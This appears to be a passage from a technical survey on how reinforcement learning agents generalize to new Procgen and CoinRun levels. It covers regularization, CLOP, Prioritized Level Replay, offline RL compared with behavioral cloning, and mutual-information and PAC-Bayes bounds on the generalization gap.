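Researchers can often raise an agent's score on new levels without adding training levels. ExpGen and LEEP change how the agent acts when it is unsure. Other methods regularize the network, which makes it harder for the network to fit the details of particular levels. Still others change how often the agent plays each level. The gains vary greatly between games, and few experiments compare them with the gain from adding levels.

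### Regularization and randomness in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tested six changes on CoinRun agents that used IMPALA-CNN and trained on 500 levels. Four came from supervised learning:

- L2 regularization penalizes large weights, which discourages the network from reacting strongly to small details.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network cannot depend on any one of them.
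- Cutout covers random rectangles of the image with random colours.
- Batch normalization rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch. This adds some noise, because the result for one image depends on the others in the batch.

The other two changes made play more random. One replaced the agent's actions with random ones at a fixed rate. The other increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading probability over several actions.

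All six improved generalization. Dropout helped less than L2 regularization, and the two kinds of randomness helped most, by about the same amount. Cobbe and colleagues do not explain why. A likely reason is that an agent often pushed off its usual route cannot rely on a memorized sequence of actions and sees more of each level.

The ranking is not entirely fair, because agents with dropout or extra randomness learned more slowly and trained for 512 million timesteps, while agents with L2 regularization trained for 256 million. All the runs also used the same 500 levels, so the results could partly depend on those levels.

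Cobbe and colleagues published the gains from regularization only as plots. In their main CoinRun results, doubling the training set from 500 levels raised IMPALA-CNN's test score by about 5 points and quadrupling it raised the score by about 11, so a regularizer would have to add as much to match the extra levels.

Agents trained with Cutout, batch normalization and L2 regularization together did only slightly better than agents trained with one of them, which suggests that all three address much the same problem. Adding random actions or a larger entropy bonus to the other methods mostly failed to help, and the researchers could not identify why.

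Cobbe and colleagues expected adding randomness to help less in games that are already unpredictable. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, random starting positions and "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous move, often failed to prevent memorization.

### Shuffling features with CLOP

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, add noise inside the network instead of to the image. Their method, CLOP (channel-consistent local permutation), works on the feature grids from IMPALA-CNN's last convolutional layer. During training, but not testing, it goes through the grid positions in random order and swaps each with a neighbour at a set probability. All the features at a position move together, so an enemy still looks like an enemy but appears in a slightly different place. The right action usually stays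 the same after this shift, so the policy learns to depend less on exact positions.

The table compares PPO with and without CLOP after 25 million timesteps on 200 easy-mode levels, averaged over five runs.

| Game | PPO training | PPO test | PPO gap | CLOP training | CLOP test | CLOP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 18.1 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 26.9 | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| BossFight | 10.3 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
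| CaveFlyer | 7.8 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chaser | 8.0 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| Climber | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| CoinRun | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Dodgeball | 10.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| FruitBot | 31.5 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 1.8 |
| Heist | 8.8 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Jumper | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Leaper | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
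| Maze | 9.9 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Miner | 12.7 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Ninja | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Plunder | 8.9 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| StarPilot | 44.7 | 36.1 | 8.6 | 45.6 | 40.9 | 4.7 |

CLOP raised the test score in thirteen games and narrowed the gap between training and test scores in fifteen. But the method with the smaller gap did not always play better on new levels. The largest proportional drop was in Plunder, where the gap halved, yet the CLOP agents scored lower than the PPO agents on both training and new levels. The same happened in CaveFlyer and Ninja. Bertoin and Rachelson suspect that CLOP agents learn these three games more slowly. In Leaper, the gap grew slightly with CLOP, from 0.6 to 0.7, while the test score rose from 6.5 to 9.2 out of 10.

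In Heist, PPO's test score of 2.7 is below the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play, while CLOP's 4.5 is above it. The test levels differed, so the comparison is rough, but CLOP may have turned a policy that was no better than random play on new levels into one that sometimes works.

Six of the games give 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise, so the odds of solving a new level can be calculated from the test score. CLOP multiplied those odds by 6.2 in Leaper, 2.2 in Heist, 1.4 in Maze, about 1.1 in CoinRun and Jumper, and 0.7 in Ninja. In the Super Mario Bros. experiment by Arimura and colleagues, training on ten times as many levels multiplied the odds of winning by between 2.8 and 4.3. Only CLOP's gain in Leaper was larger than that, though the comparison is between different games. Much of the Leaper gain came from learning the game better, since the training score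 also rose from 7.1 to 9.9.

Bertoin and Rachelson also tested two variants of CLOP, one that swaps distant positions and one that swaps each feature separately. Both generalized better than plain PPO but, in most games, less well than CLOP, so some of the benefit comes from noise alone and the rest from keeping objects roughly intact. In a few games they also applied CLOP to the value estimate, which made results worse. This fits Raileanu and Fergus's finding that memorization does less harm when it is confined to the value network.

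In hard mode, with 500 levels and 200 million timesteps, CLOP beat PPO in thirteen of the sixteen games. Cutout, which had helped in CoinRun, often lowered test scores in the three hard-mode games where the researchers tried it. Combining CLOP with IDAAC brought no consistent gain, much like combining regularizers in CoinRun.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Agents normally play every training level equally often. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, instead made agents spend more time on the levels from which they were likely to learn most. Their method, PLR, works as follows:

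1. Before each episode, choose between a new training level and one the agent has already played. The probability of a replay equals the share of training levels played so far, so once the agent has tried them all, every episode is a replay.
2. After the episode, score the level by the average size of the advantage estimates, ignoring their sign. A high score means that the agent did much better or much worse than its value estimate predicted.
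3. Rank the levels by score and choose replays mainly from the top of the ranking.
4. Reserve some replays for levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

The probability of replaying level $l$ is

$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}(l)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}(j)^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_l}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

where $c$ is the number of episodes so far and $C_l$ is the episode in which level $l$ last came up. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\rho$ to 0.1. The first term then makes the top level $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as the second, so about nine in ten replays go to whichever level ranks first at that moment. Playing it updates its score, which lets other levels move up.

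The score is meant to find levels at the edge of the agent's ability. If an agent always solves a level, or always fails it, it can predict the result and the score is low. If it succeeds only sometimes, its predictions are often wrong and the score is higher. PLR can therefore build a curriculum without information about how difficult each level is. In two MiniGrid tasks where the difficulty was known, PLR gradually moved from easier levels to harder ones, although in one task this shift began only after about 4,000 updates.

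The next table gives test scores after training on 200 easy-mode Procgen levels. UCB-DrAC is an image augmentation method that learns which transformation, such as cropping, works best in each game. The last two rows average each method's score as a percentage of PPO's.

| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | PLR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
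| Leaper | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Plunder | 5.1 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| All sixteen games | 100% | 130% | 128% | 176% |
| Without BigFish and Dodgeball | 100% | 110% | 118% | 130% |

PLR raised test scores significantly in ten of the sixteen games. Combining it with UCB-DrAC raised scores by 76 percent, but much of that gain comes from BigFish and Dodgeball, where PPO scored so low that modest gains in points are large percentage gains. Across the other fourteen games, the combination gained 30 percent, close to the sum of the two methods' separate gains. These methods may combine better than several regularizers do because UCB-DrAC's augmentation changes what the agent sees, while PLR changes which levels it plays.

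Percentage gains from different papers are hard to compare because the papers' PPO baselines differ. In StarPilot, plain PPO scored 36.1 in Bertoin and Rachelson's experiments and 26.8 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where every method tested, including PLR, scored below 36.1.

In one MiniGrid task, PLR agents with 6,000 training levels did better on new levels than agents that sampled uniformly from the full set of about 4 billion. Andres and colleagues found that about 1,000 levels were enough to bring test scores close to training scores in similar MiniGrid tasks, so 6,000 was probably plenty, and PLR's advantage came from a better order of practice. A version of PLR that used the full set also beat uniform sampling. These results do not mean that PLR can replace variety when levels are scarce.

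### Choosing which levels to train on

PLR's Procgen results are good evidence that some levels are more useful for training than others, since the agents had the same 200 levels and number of timesteps, and only the amount of practice on each level changed. In *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs*, Yang, Yang and Tang (2021) left some levels out entirely. Their method trains the agent on a small subset of 400 CoinRun levels, tests it on the unused levels, adds those it plays worst, and repeats until the training set reaches 200.

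After 4 million timesteps, including the testing, these agents solved 61.6 percent of 600 new levels. Agents that trained on all 400 levels for 8 million timesteps solved 61.4 percent. Each figure is the average of 20 runs. Training on half the levels for half as long therefore seemed to work about as well.

The evidence is weak, however. The choice of levels matters only if agents trained on the selected levels outscore agents trained on 200 random ones. Yang and colleagues report a significant difference, but the results they list for random levels, including the worst run, are identical to those for all 400 levels, which may be a copying error. They also give two scores, 61.4 and 64.1 percent, for what appears to be the same 400-level baseline. If the second is correct, the agents trained on selected levels did worse than the baseline. Training was also very short, and Cobbe and colleagues'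 agents did better with only 100 levels after 256 million timesteps.

Researchers could also try to create extra levels from the ones they have. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) simulates slightly different versions of a physical system by calculating how its behaviour changes with a quantity such as friction. This method cannot work with seeds, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels.

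### The remaining distance to unlimited levels

One way to measure how far a method can stand in for more levels is to ask how much of the older method's distance to unlimited levels it closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}}}{U_{\text{old}} - T_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $T$ is the test score after training on a limited set of levels, and $U$ is the test score after training on unlimited levels. The table applies this to three pairs of methods with published scores for both conditions: two networks in CoinRun, two entries in the NeurIPS competition, and two versions of MuZero.

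| Method | Limited set | Test score, limited | Test score, unlimited | Own distance | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 500 levels | 70.5% | 90.0% | 19.5 points | – |
| IMPALA-CNN | 500 levels | 80.3% | 98.3% | 18.0 points | 50% |
| Competition PPO baseline | 200 levels | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.17 | – |
| TRI | 200 levels | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.16 | 240% |
| MuZero | 500 levels | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 | – |
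| MuZero with reconstruction | 500 levels | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 39% |

The better methods raised scores without making extra levels much less valuable. TRI's 200-level agent far outscored the PPO baseline with unlimited levels, but TRI and IMPALA-CNN still gained almost as much from unlimited levels as the methods they beat, and MuZero with reconstruction gained twice as much. The competition figures are rough because a team's two agents could differ in more than their training levels, and the MuZero figures are rough because there were few runs.

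Recent Procgen papers concentrate on the 200-level score. Trumpp and colleagues raised it with average pooling. They also tried removing weights during training and resetting inactive units, which had helped other kinds of agents, but neither method improved on IMPALA-CNN. Klein and colleagues built an agent, HYPER++, whose last layers represent situations in hyperbolic space. Volume there grows exponentially with distance, just as the number of possible futures in a game grows exponentially with time. HYPER++ had an interquartile mean of 0.40 on new levels, compared with 0.35 for an agent with ordinary geometry and the same other improvements. The highest of these recent scores is the 0.674 from *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, but network and image sizes differed, so the scores do not show which idea works best.

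Neither Trumpp and colleagues nor Klein and colleagues report what share of the test-score gap between fixed and unlimited training levels their methods close. Trumpp and colleagues trained agents on both but show the scores for unlimited levels only as curves. Measuring the share properly would require training both the old and the new method on unlimited levels as well. For PPO in easy mode, with three runs of each of the sixteen games, that would take about 290 extra GPU-hours, roughly doubling the compute needed for a standard comparison.

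## Learning from recorded play: level count in offline training

An agent can also learn from recordings of another agent's play, without playing during training. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mediratta, You and colleagues compared six ways of doing this on Procgen. Recordings from more levels raised scores on new levels, while more recordings from the same levels hardly helped. Copying the recorded actions also worked better, on average, than methods designed to improve on those actions.

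### Copying actions and learning from rewards

A recording is a list of transitions, one per timestep. Each contains the image, the action, the reward and whether the episode ended. Behavioral cloning uses only the images and actions. It trains a policy to give the recorded actions a high probability, by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded transitions. The clone has no way of telling good actions from bad ones, so a clone of a poor player will usually play poorly.

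Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, in order to find a policy better than the one in the recordings. Many of its methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing well afterwards. They train this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The maximum covers every possible action, including ones that never occur in the recordings. If the network overestimates one of those, the error spreads to the situations that lead there. An agent that plays for itself would try the action and find out, but an offline agent cannot. Most offline methods therefore discourage actions that are rare or missing in the recordings.

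Mediratta and colleagues compared these six methods:

- Behavioral cloning copies the recorded actions.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among actions that the recordings make likely in a given situation.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) pushes its value estimates up for recorded actions and down for others.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how good the best recorded actions are, without evaluating unrecorded ones.
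- Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent play and the amount of reward still to come. During testing, the researchers set that amount to a high value.
- The behavioral cloning transformer works the same way but without the reward target.

The recordings came from a PPO agent trained on 200 easy-mode levels of each game for 25 million timesteps. The trained agent then played those levels until it had produced 1 million transitions. The next 50 levels were used to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and all later levels were used for testing.

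### More levels with the same amount of data

In the main experiment, Mediratta and colleagues varied the number of levels in the recordings (200, 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000) but kept the recordings at 1 million transitions per game. For each level count, they trained a new PPO agent on that many levels for 25 million timesteps and recorded its play. They then trained all six methods on the recordings, three times each and with the same settings throughout, and tested them on 100 new levels.

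For every method, training scores barely changed as the number of levels grew, while test scores rose and the gap between them shrank. The researchers published these averages across the sixteen games only as plots. In the online experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, test scores also rose with the number of levels, but training scores often rose too.

The table shows how thinly the recordings covered each level, along with the figures for a second experiment that added data without adding levels.

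| Experiment | Level count | Total transitions | Transitions per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| More levels | 200 | 1 million | 5,000 |
| More levels | 400 | 1 million | 2,500 |
| More levels | 800 | 1 million | 1,250 |
| More levels | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| More levels | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| More levels | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |
| More data | 200 | 5 million | 25,000 |
| More data | 200 | 10 million | 50,000 |

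A million transitions spread over 100,000 levels would average ten per level, which is rarely enough for a whole episode, so the recordings cannot have included every level. If an average episode lasts 100 timesteps, a million transitions contain 10,000 episodes. If the PPO agent played a randomly chosen level each time, the recordings would include about 6,300 different levels out of 10,000, or about 9,500 out of 100,000. Raising the level count from 10,000 to 100,000 would therefore increase the number of different levels in the recordings by only about half.

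This also affects the training score. In their main comparison of methods, Mediratta and colleagues measured it on randomly chosen training levels. If they did the same here, about nine in ten of the "training" levels in the largest condition never appeared in the recordings, and the gap between training and test scores would be small whatever the agents had learned. The rise in test scores doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that variety helps than the shrinking gap is.

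### Changes in the recorded play

Each set of levels had its own PPO agent, so the recordings differed in both the number of levels and the agent playing them. An agent trained on 200 levels can follow memorized routes, and a clone then has to copy moves it can't predict from the image. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has to rely more on what it sees, so copying its play may work better on new levels.

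Clones in this study usually scored close to the player they copied, so the flat training scores suggest that the PPO agents did not become much better or worse at their own levels. But two players with the same score can play differently. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compared clones of human players on 200 levels of Maze and Heist. Some players saw the normal screen and others saw a version with information hidden, but the recordings kept the full image. With the same number of training levels, clones of the second group did better on new levels. A player who cannot see the route presumably has to search for it, and searching is useful in any maze.

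A cleaner version of the Procgen experiment would train one PPO agent on a very large set of levels and record it playing 200 of them, then 400, and so on. This would vary the number of recorded levels while keeping the agent the same.

### More data from the same 200 levels

When Mediratta and colleagues kept the 200 levels and increased the recordings from 1 million to 10 million transitions, training and test scores both rose slightly and the gap between them stayed almost constant. Test scores improved more when they spread the original 1 million transitions across more levels.

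One likely reason is that a trained agent tends to play a familiar level in much the same way each time, so extra recordings of that level contain few new situations.

Training on 1 million transitions continued until the score on the validation levels had not improved for ten passes over the data, but training on 5 or 10 million stopped after three passes. The larger datasets might therefore have helped more with longer training. A very large benefit seems unlikely, because three passes over 10 million transitions involve as much training as 30 passes over 1 million, and many of the methods had begun to overfit the smaller dataset within 10 to 20 passes.

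In another variation, the researchers recorded ten episodes on each of 200, 400, 800 or 1,000 levels, so the total data grew with the level count. The trend was similar to that with a fixed total, and they concluded that the amount of data per level does not affect generalization. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, since ten episodes per level may already be plenty and the experiment stopped at 1,000 levels.

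Larger datasets of weaker play didn't produce good agents either. Mediratta and colleagues sampled 1, 5 and 10 million transitions from a PPO agent's entire training run, including its poor early play. On both training and new levels, all six methods had average normalized returns between about −0.16 and 0.04, where 0 is the score of an agent that cannot see the screen. These scores are surprisingly low, because PPO played reasonably well for much of that run. The researchers suggest that the samples were too sparse to cover the situations that arise in play.

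### Behavioral cloning against offline reinforcement learning

With 1 million expert transitions from 200 levels, behavioral cloning had the highest average score on both training and new levels. The table shows eight of the sixteen games.

| Game | Cloning, training / test | CQL, training / test | IQL, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 7.16 / 5.87 | 8.57 / 8.13 | 8.45 / 7.62 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 / 17.69 | 26.36 / 22.42 | 24.11 / 22.88 |
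| FruitBot | 27.35 / 21.18 | 19.42 / 16.99 | 27.51 / 25.22 |
| CoinRun | 9.48 / 8.26 | 8.58 / 7.22 | 8.52 / 7.74 |
| Maze | 9.00 / 4.46 | 7.34 / 3.04 | 7.48 / 2.68 |
| Heist | 7.78 / 2.42 | 3.74 / 0.44 | 5.02 / 0.58 |
| Climber | 8.27 / 4.91 | 1.89 / 0.98 | 5.22 / 2.33 |
| Miner | 12.36 / 7.85 | 6.98 / 2.21 | 8.48 / 1.66 |

Cloning did not lead in every game. CQL beat it on new levels in BossFight and StarPilot, and IQL also beat it in FruitBot and, narrowly, in BigFish.

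Cloning still had the highest average score on new levels when the recordings contained mistakes, although such recordings should give methods that use rewards an advantage. Mediratta and colleagues tested this by mixing expert play with play from an earlier version of the PPO agent that scored half as much.

When agents trained and were tested on a single level, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games with mixed recordings. On a second level, it matched or beat cloning in nine of the sixteen games, and it was ahead in BigFish, FruitBot, Heist and Jumper. Because the methods could learn Procgen games from recordings, a basic programming error is an unlikely explanation for their poor results across 200 levels.

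On average, all six methods did worse on new levels than the online PPO agent whose play they had learned from.

### Caution as an explanation

Mediratta and colleagues think that offline reinforcement learning falls behind behavioral cloning because it avoids actions it has not seen. Much of a new level is unfamiliar to the agent, and this caution may lead it to choose poorly. A cloned agent isn't constrained in this way and can do whatever worked in the most similar recorded situation.

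Most of the gap between CQL and cloning in Climber and Miner comes from CQL failing to learn the training levels. If caution in unfamiliar situations were the main problem, CQL should keep up with cloning on the training levels and fall behind on new ones. But in Climber, cloning led CQL by 6.4 points on training levels and 3.9 on new ones, and in Miner it led by 5.4 and 5.6. Caution may also hurt on training levels, since an agent can reach unfamiliar situations there by making a mistake. Mediratta and colleagues note that methods in Procgen are usually underfitting, meaning that they have not fully learned even their training levels.

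In Heist, the three offline reinforcement learning methods scored between 0.44 and 0.58 on new levels, far below the score Keshari measured for random play on other levels. BCQ and CQL normally take the action with the highest estimated value, so they may have repeated failed moves. Keshari suspects the same of PPO agents that always take their most probable action.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that how consistently a method underestimates the value of actions matters more than how much it underestimates them. A method can underestimate every action and still choose correctly, as long as it treats equivalent situations alike. But if it underestimates some situations more than others only because the recordings cover them unevenly, the network learns differences that do not exist in the game.

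They proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks in tasks with a known symmetry, and tested it on a simulated arm that trained in four positions and then had to work at any rotation. Test scores stayed close to optimal when the underestimates respected the symmetry, even with errors ten times the maximum return, but fell as errors grew when the underestimates broke it. The proofs assume that the agent already plays its training levels perfectly, which CQL and IQL did not do in Procgen. The work weakens the general argument against caution but does not explain the Procgen results.

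### Training on imagined play

Mediratta and colleagues instead attribute online PPO's lead to the data it collects for itself, which covers a wider range of situations than a fixed recording. *Imagined Autocurricula* gives offline agents some of that variety through a world model, which generates each new image from the previous four images and actions. An imagined episode starts from a recorded situation, but the agent can then try actions that the recorded player never took.

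About half the time, the method picks a new starting situation and a random length for the imagined episode. Otherwise it uses Prioritized Level Replay to return to a situation where play went better than the agent expected, and reuses that episode's length. Agents trained this way on recordings of mixed quality did better on new levels of seven Procgen games than agents trained with existing offline methods.

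This fits the explanation for PPO's lead, although the agents also had a curriculum and a network with memory. Every imagined episode began in one of 200 recorded levels, so the result does not show how many extra levels would help as much as imagined play.

### Student replications at Delft

Four bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tried to replicate the comparison with cloning in a much smaller game. Lipinskas (2024) tested CQL in *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL*, and Tarazona Rodriguez (2024) tested IQL in *Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The other two started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm designed for online training. Geist (2024) added a cloning term to SAC in *Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In *Closing the Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning with WSAC-N*, Museur (2024) combined several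 value networks and gave less weight to estimates on which the networks disagreed.

The game is a small grid of four rooms in which the agent must reach a goal. All four students trained their agents on 40 tasks, then tested them on 40 tasks with new starting points in familiar layouts and on another 40 that the agents could not have reached from any training task, usually because the layout was new.

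| Student | Compared with cloning on new tasks | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Lipinskas | About equal, and ahead on the largest random-walk dataset | Clear gains |
| Tarazona Rodriguez | Much worse | Not tested |
| Geist | Close with optimal play, less reliable with mixed play | Gains, except with optimal play |
| Museur | Worse | Negligible |

None of the students varied the number of training tasks, so their theses test how the methods compare and how data size affects the results, but not how level count does.

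Their disagreement about data size plausibly comes from differences in how varied the recorded play was. In Geist's results, additional recordings of optimal play repeated the same routes and did not raise scores. When the recorded player made mistakes, additional episodes visited new parts of the grid, and scores rose. Lipinskas's largest gains also came from varied play, in recordings that began with a random walk. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 transitions raised cloning's score on new layouts by about 70 percent and almost doubled CQL's. Museur tried to hold variety constant by using the same random seeds for every dataset size, and found little benefit from nine times as much data. The trained PPO agent recorded by Mediratta and colleagues probably varies its play much less than a random walk does, which may explain why Lipinskas sees a conflict with their results.

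These were small projects, and the random seed often affected scores more than the training settings did. Tarazona Rodriguez's IQL agents also did much worse than behavior-cloned agents on the training tasks, so, as in Procgen, their low test scores may reflect poor learning more than poor generalization.

### Recordings of several agents

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of training tasks in recordings of cooperating agents. Each task is a hand-chosen setting, such as a warehouse layout with a certain number of robots. The researchers deliberately chose test tasks that differ from the training tasks. In each of four environments, they increased the number of training tasks from one to between five and ten.

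Scores on new tasks generally rose with the number of training tasks and then levelled off. Averaged over three algorithms, training on several tasks multiplied these scores by up to 5.4 in the warehouse, 3.2 in a battle game, 2.9 in a game about connecting points on a grid and 1.3 in a foraging game. Because each added task also added recordings, Hidaoui and colleagues separately tried adding transitions in the warehouse while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Training scores rose but test scores levelled off, much as in Procgen, whereas larger networks raised both.

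In their comparison, by contrast, offline reinforcement learning generally beat cloning, especially on recordings of mixed quality. All the algorithms used the same network, so its design cannot explain the difference. However, to help with learning several tasks at once, the reinforcement learning versions predicted which range a value falls in instead of the exact value, which makes training less sensitive to differences in reward size. If CQL and IQL did badly in Procgen mainly because they failed to learn their 200 training levels, the same change might help them there.

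## Whether the gap follows a predictable curve

If the gap between training and test scores followed a known formula, researchers could measure it on a few small sets of levels and calculate how many levels they need. In theory, the upper limit on the gap can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of levels. The measured gaps in CoinRun and RandomMazes do not follow this or any other single power law, because they shrink slowly at first and much faster later. Researchers have fitted power laws in the number of training environments for robots and language-model agents, but over fairly narrow ranges.

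### Levels as random samples

Suppose a researcher fixes a policy first and then draws $N$ random levels to test it on. Its average score on those levels will differ from its true average by chance. If scores on single levels span a range of width $C$, the standard deviation of the average is at most

$$\frac{C}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

When an agent either solves a level or fails, that is 5 percentage points for 100 levels and half a point for 10,000.

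Training changes the problem, because it picks the policy after seeing the levels and favours policies that happen to do well on them. How far this can inflate the training score depends on how much the policy reflects those particular levels. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, express this dependence as mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Their bound is

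$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_I\big[V^I_\pi(\emptyset) - V_\pi(\emptyset)\big]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\;\mathrm{MI}(I,\ \pi\circ b)}$$

where:

- $I$ is the set of training levels, and $|I|$ is the number of levels in it, $N$.
- $b$ condenses what the agent has seen, done and earned so far in an episode into an internal summary. $\pi$ chooses an action from that summary, so $\pi\circ b$ is the whole agent.
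- $V_\pi(\emptyset)$ is the expected discounted return at the start of an episode, before the agent has seen anything, averaged over all possible levels. $V^I_\pi(\emptyset)$ is the same average over the training levels.
- $C$ is the width of the range of possible values, which lie between $-C/2$ and $C/2$.
- $\mathrm{MI}$ is the mutual information between the training set and the trained agent, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).
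- $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over random draws of the training set.

The published lemma differs slightly in that it takes the absolute value before averaging, which cannot be right. A policy fixed in advance has no mutual information with the training set, so the bound would be zero, but the policy's score on a sample of levels still varies by chance. The main text also puts the mutual information outside the square root, while the appendix proof has it inside.

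If the mutual information stayed constant, four times as many levels would halve the bound. But the mutual information can grow with the training set. If an agent stored a fixed amount of information about every level, the mutual information would be proportional to $N$. This would cancel the $N$ in the denominator, and the bound would not shrink.

The bound also gives a minimum for how much information about the training set the agent must have stored. If the value is the share of levels solved, then $C = 1$, and Nature-CNN's gap of 27 points on 500 CoinRun levels requires at least 19 nats (27 bits). Listing 500 seeds takes up to 16,000 bits, and the bound allows any gap for a network that stored even a few percent of that.

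### Policy ensembles on 500 CoinRun levels

Bertran and colleagues also explain why training tends to increase the mutual information. An agent that recognizes a training level can make a running jump because it has learned that there is no danger where it will land. They proved that an agent using only information useful on every level may score lower on its training levels than one that identifies them.

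Their remedy resembles LEEP, which appeared a year later. They divided 500 CoinRun levels into ten subsets and gave each its own policy and value estimate on top of a shared network. The agent followed the average of the ten policies, both when collecting all the training data and when playing new levels, so a trick that worked on only one subset had little influence on how it played.

All the agents used IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM and trained for 256 million frames. The table gives average returns, where reaching the coin is worth 10 points.

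| Method | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| Batch normalization and L2 | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| Batch normalization, L2 and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Policy ensemble, with batch normalization and L2 | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Batch normalization and L2, unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The ensemble closed about half the distance between the first agent's test score and the score with unlimited levels. It scored only 0.24 points higher than Cutout, and each score had a reported uncertainty of about 0.2, so the evidence that it beats ordinary regularization is weaker.

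The agents' speed fits the explanation, since an agent that knows what lies ahead can move faster. On training levels that both agents solved, the agent trained on unlimited levels took 4.65 frames longer on average than the first agent, and the ensemble took 2.73 frames longer, in episodes that lasted only about 45 to 50 frames. The difference varied widely from level to level.

Bertran and colleagues then let each policy collect its own data instead of using the average policy. Test scores were lower, so the method of collecting data accounts for part of the benefit. The experiment supports the idea of making agents less dependent on particular levels. But it did not measure the mutual information, and it used only one finite training set size, so it provides no evidence about how fast the gap shrinks with $N$.

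### Measuring what the network knows about its levels

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels of each Procgen game. They measured how well a simple classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal features. Agents whose levels were easier to identify this way tended to have larger generalization gaps, and the correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance.

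Garcin and colleagues also tried choosing training levels to keep this information low. This narrowed the gap more than any other sampling method they tested, but it lowered training scores too much to be worthwhile. Prioritized Level Replay worked better, narrowing the gap while slightly improving training scores. They suggest this is because accurate value estimates depend on recognizing the level, so favouring levels with poor estimates steers the agent away from those it has started to memorize.

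The classifier measures information about which training level the agent is currently playing, which cannot exceed $\ln N$ nats, or 6.2 nats for 500 CoinRun levels. The bound requires information about the whole training set, which can be much larger. Using 6.2 nats in the bound would limit the gap to 16 points, but Nature-CNN's measured gap was 27. The classifier can therefore indicate overfitting, but it does not provide a valid limit on the gap.

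### Why a bound is not a forecast

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived a bound that researchers can calculate from the training data. It applies to an agent that draws its policy at random from a distribution $P$. The researcher chooses a starting distribution $P_0$ before seeing any training environments, then adjusts it to get $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ environments,

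$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C_S$ is the average cost on the training environments and $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average cost on all environments, both on a scale from 0 to 1. $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. It plays much the same role as mutual information in the other bound, but the researcher knows both distributions and can compute the divergence.

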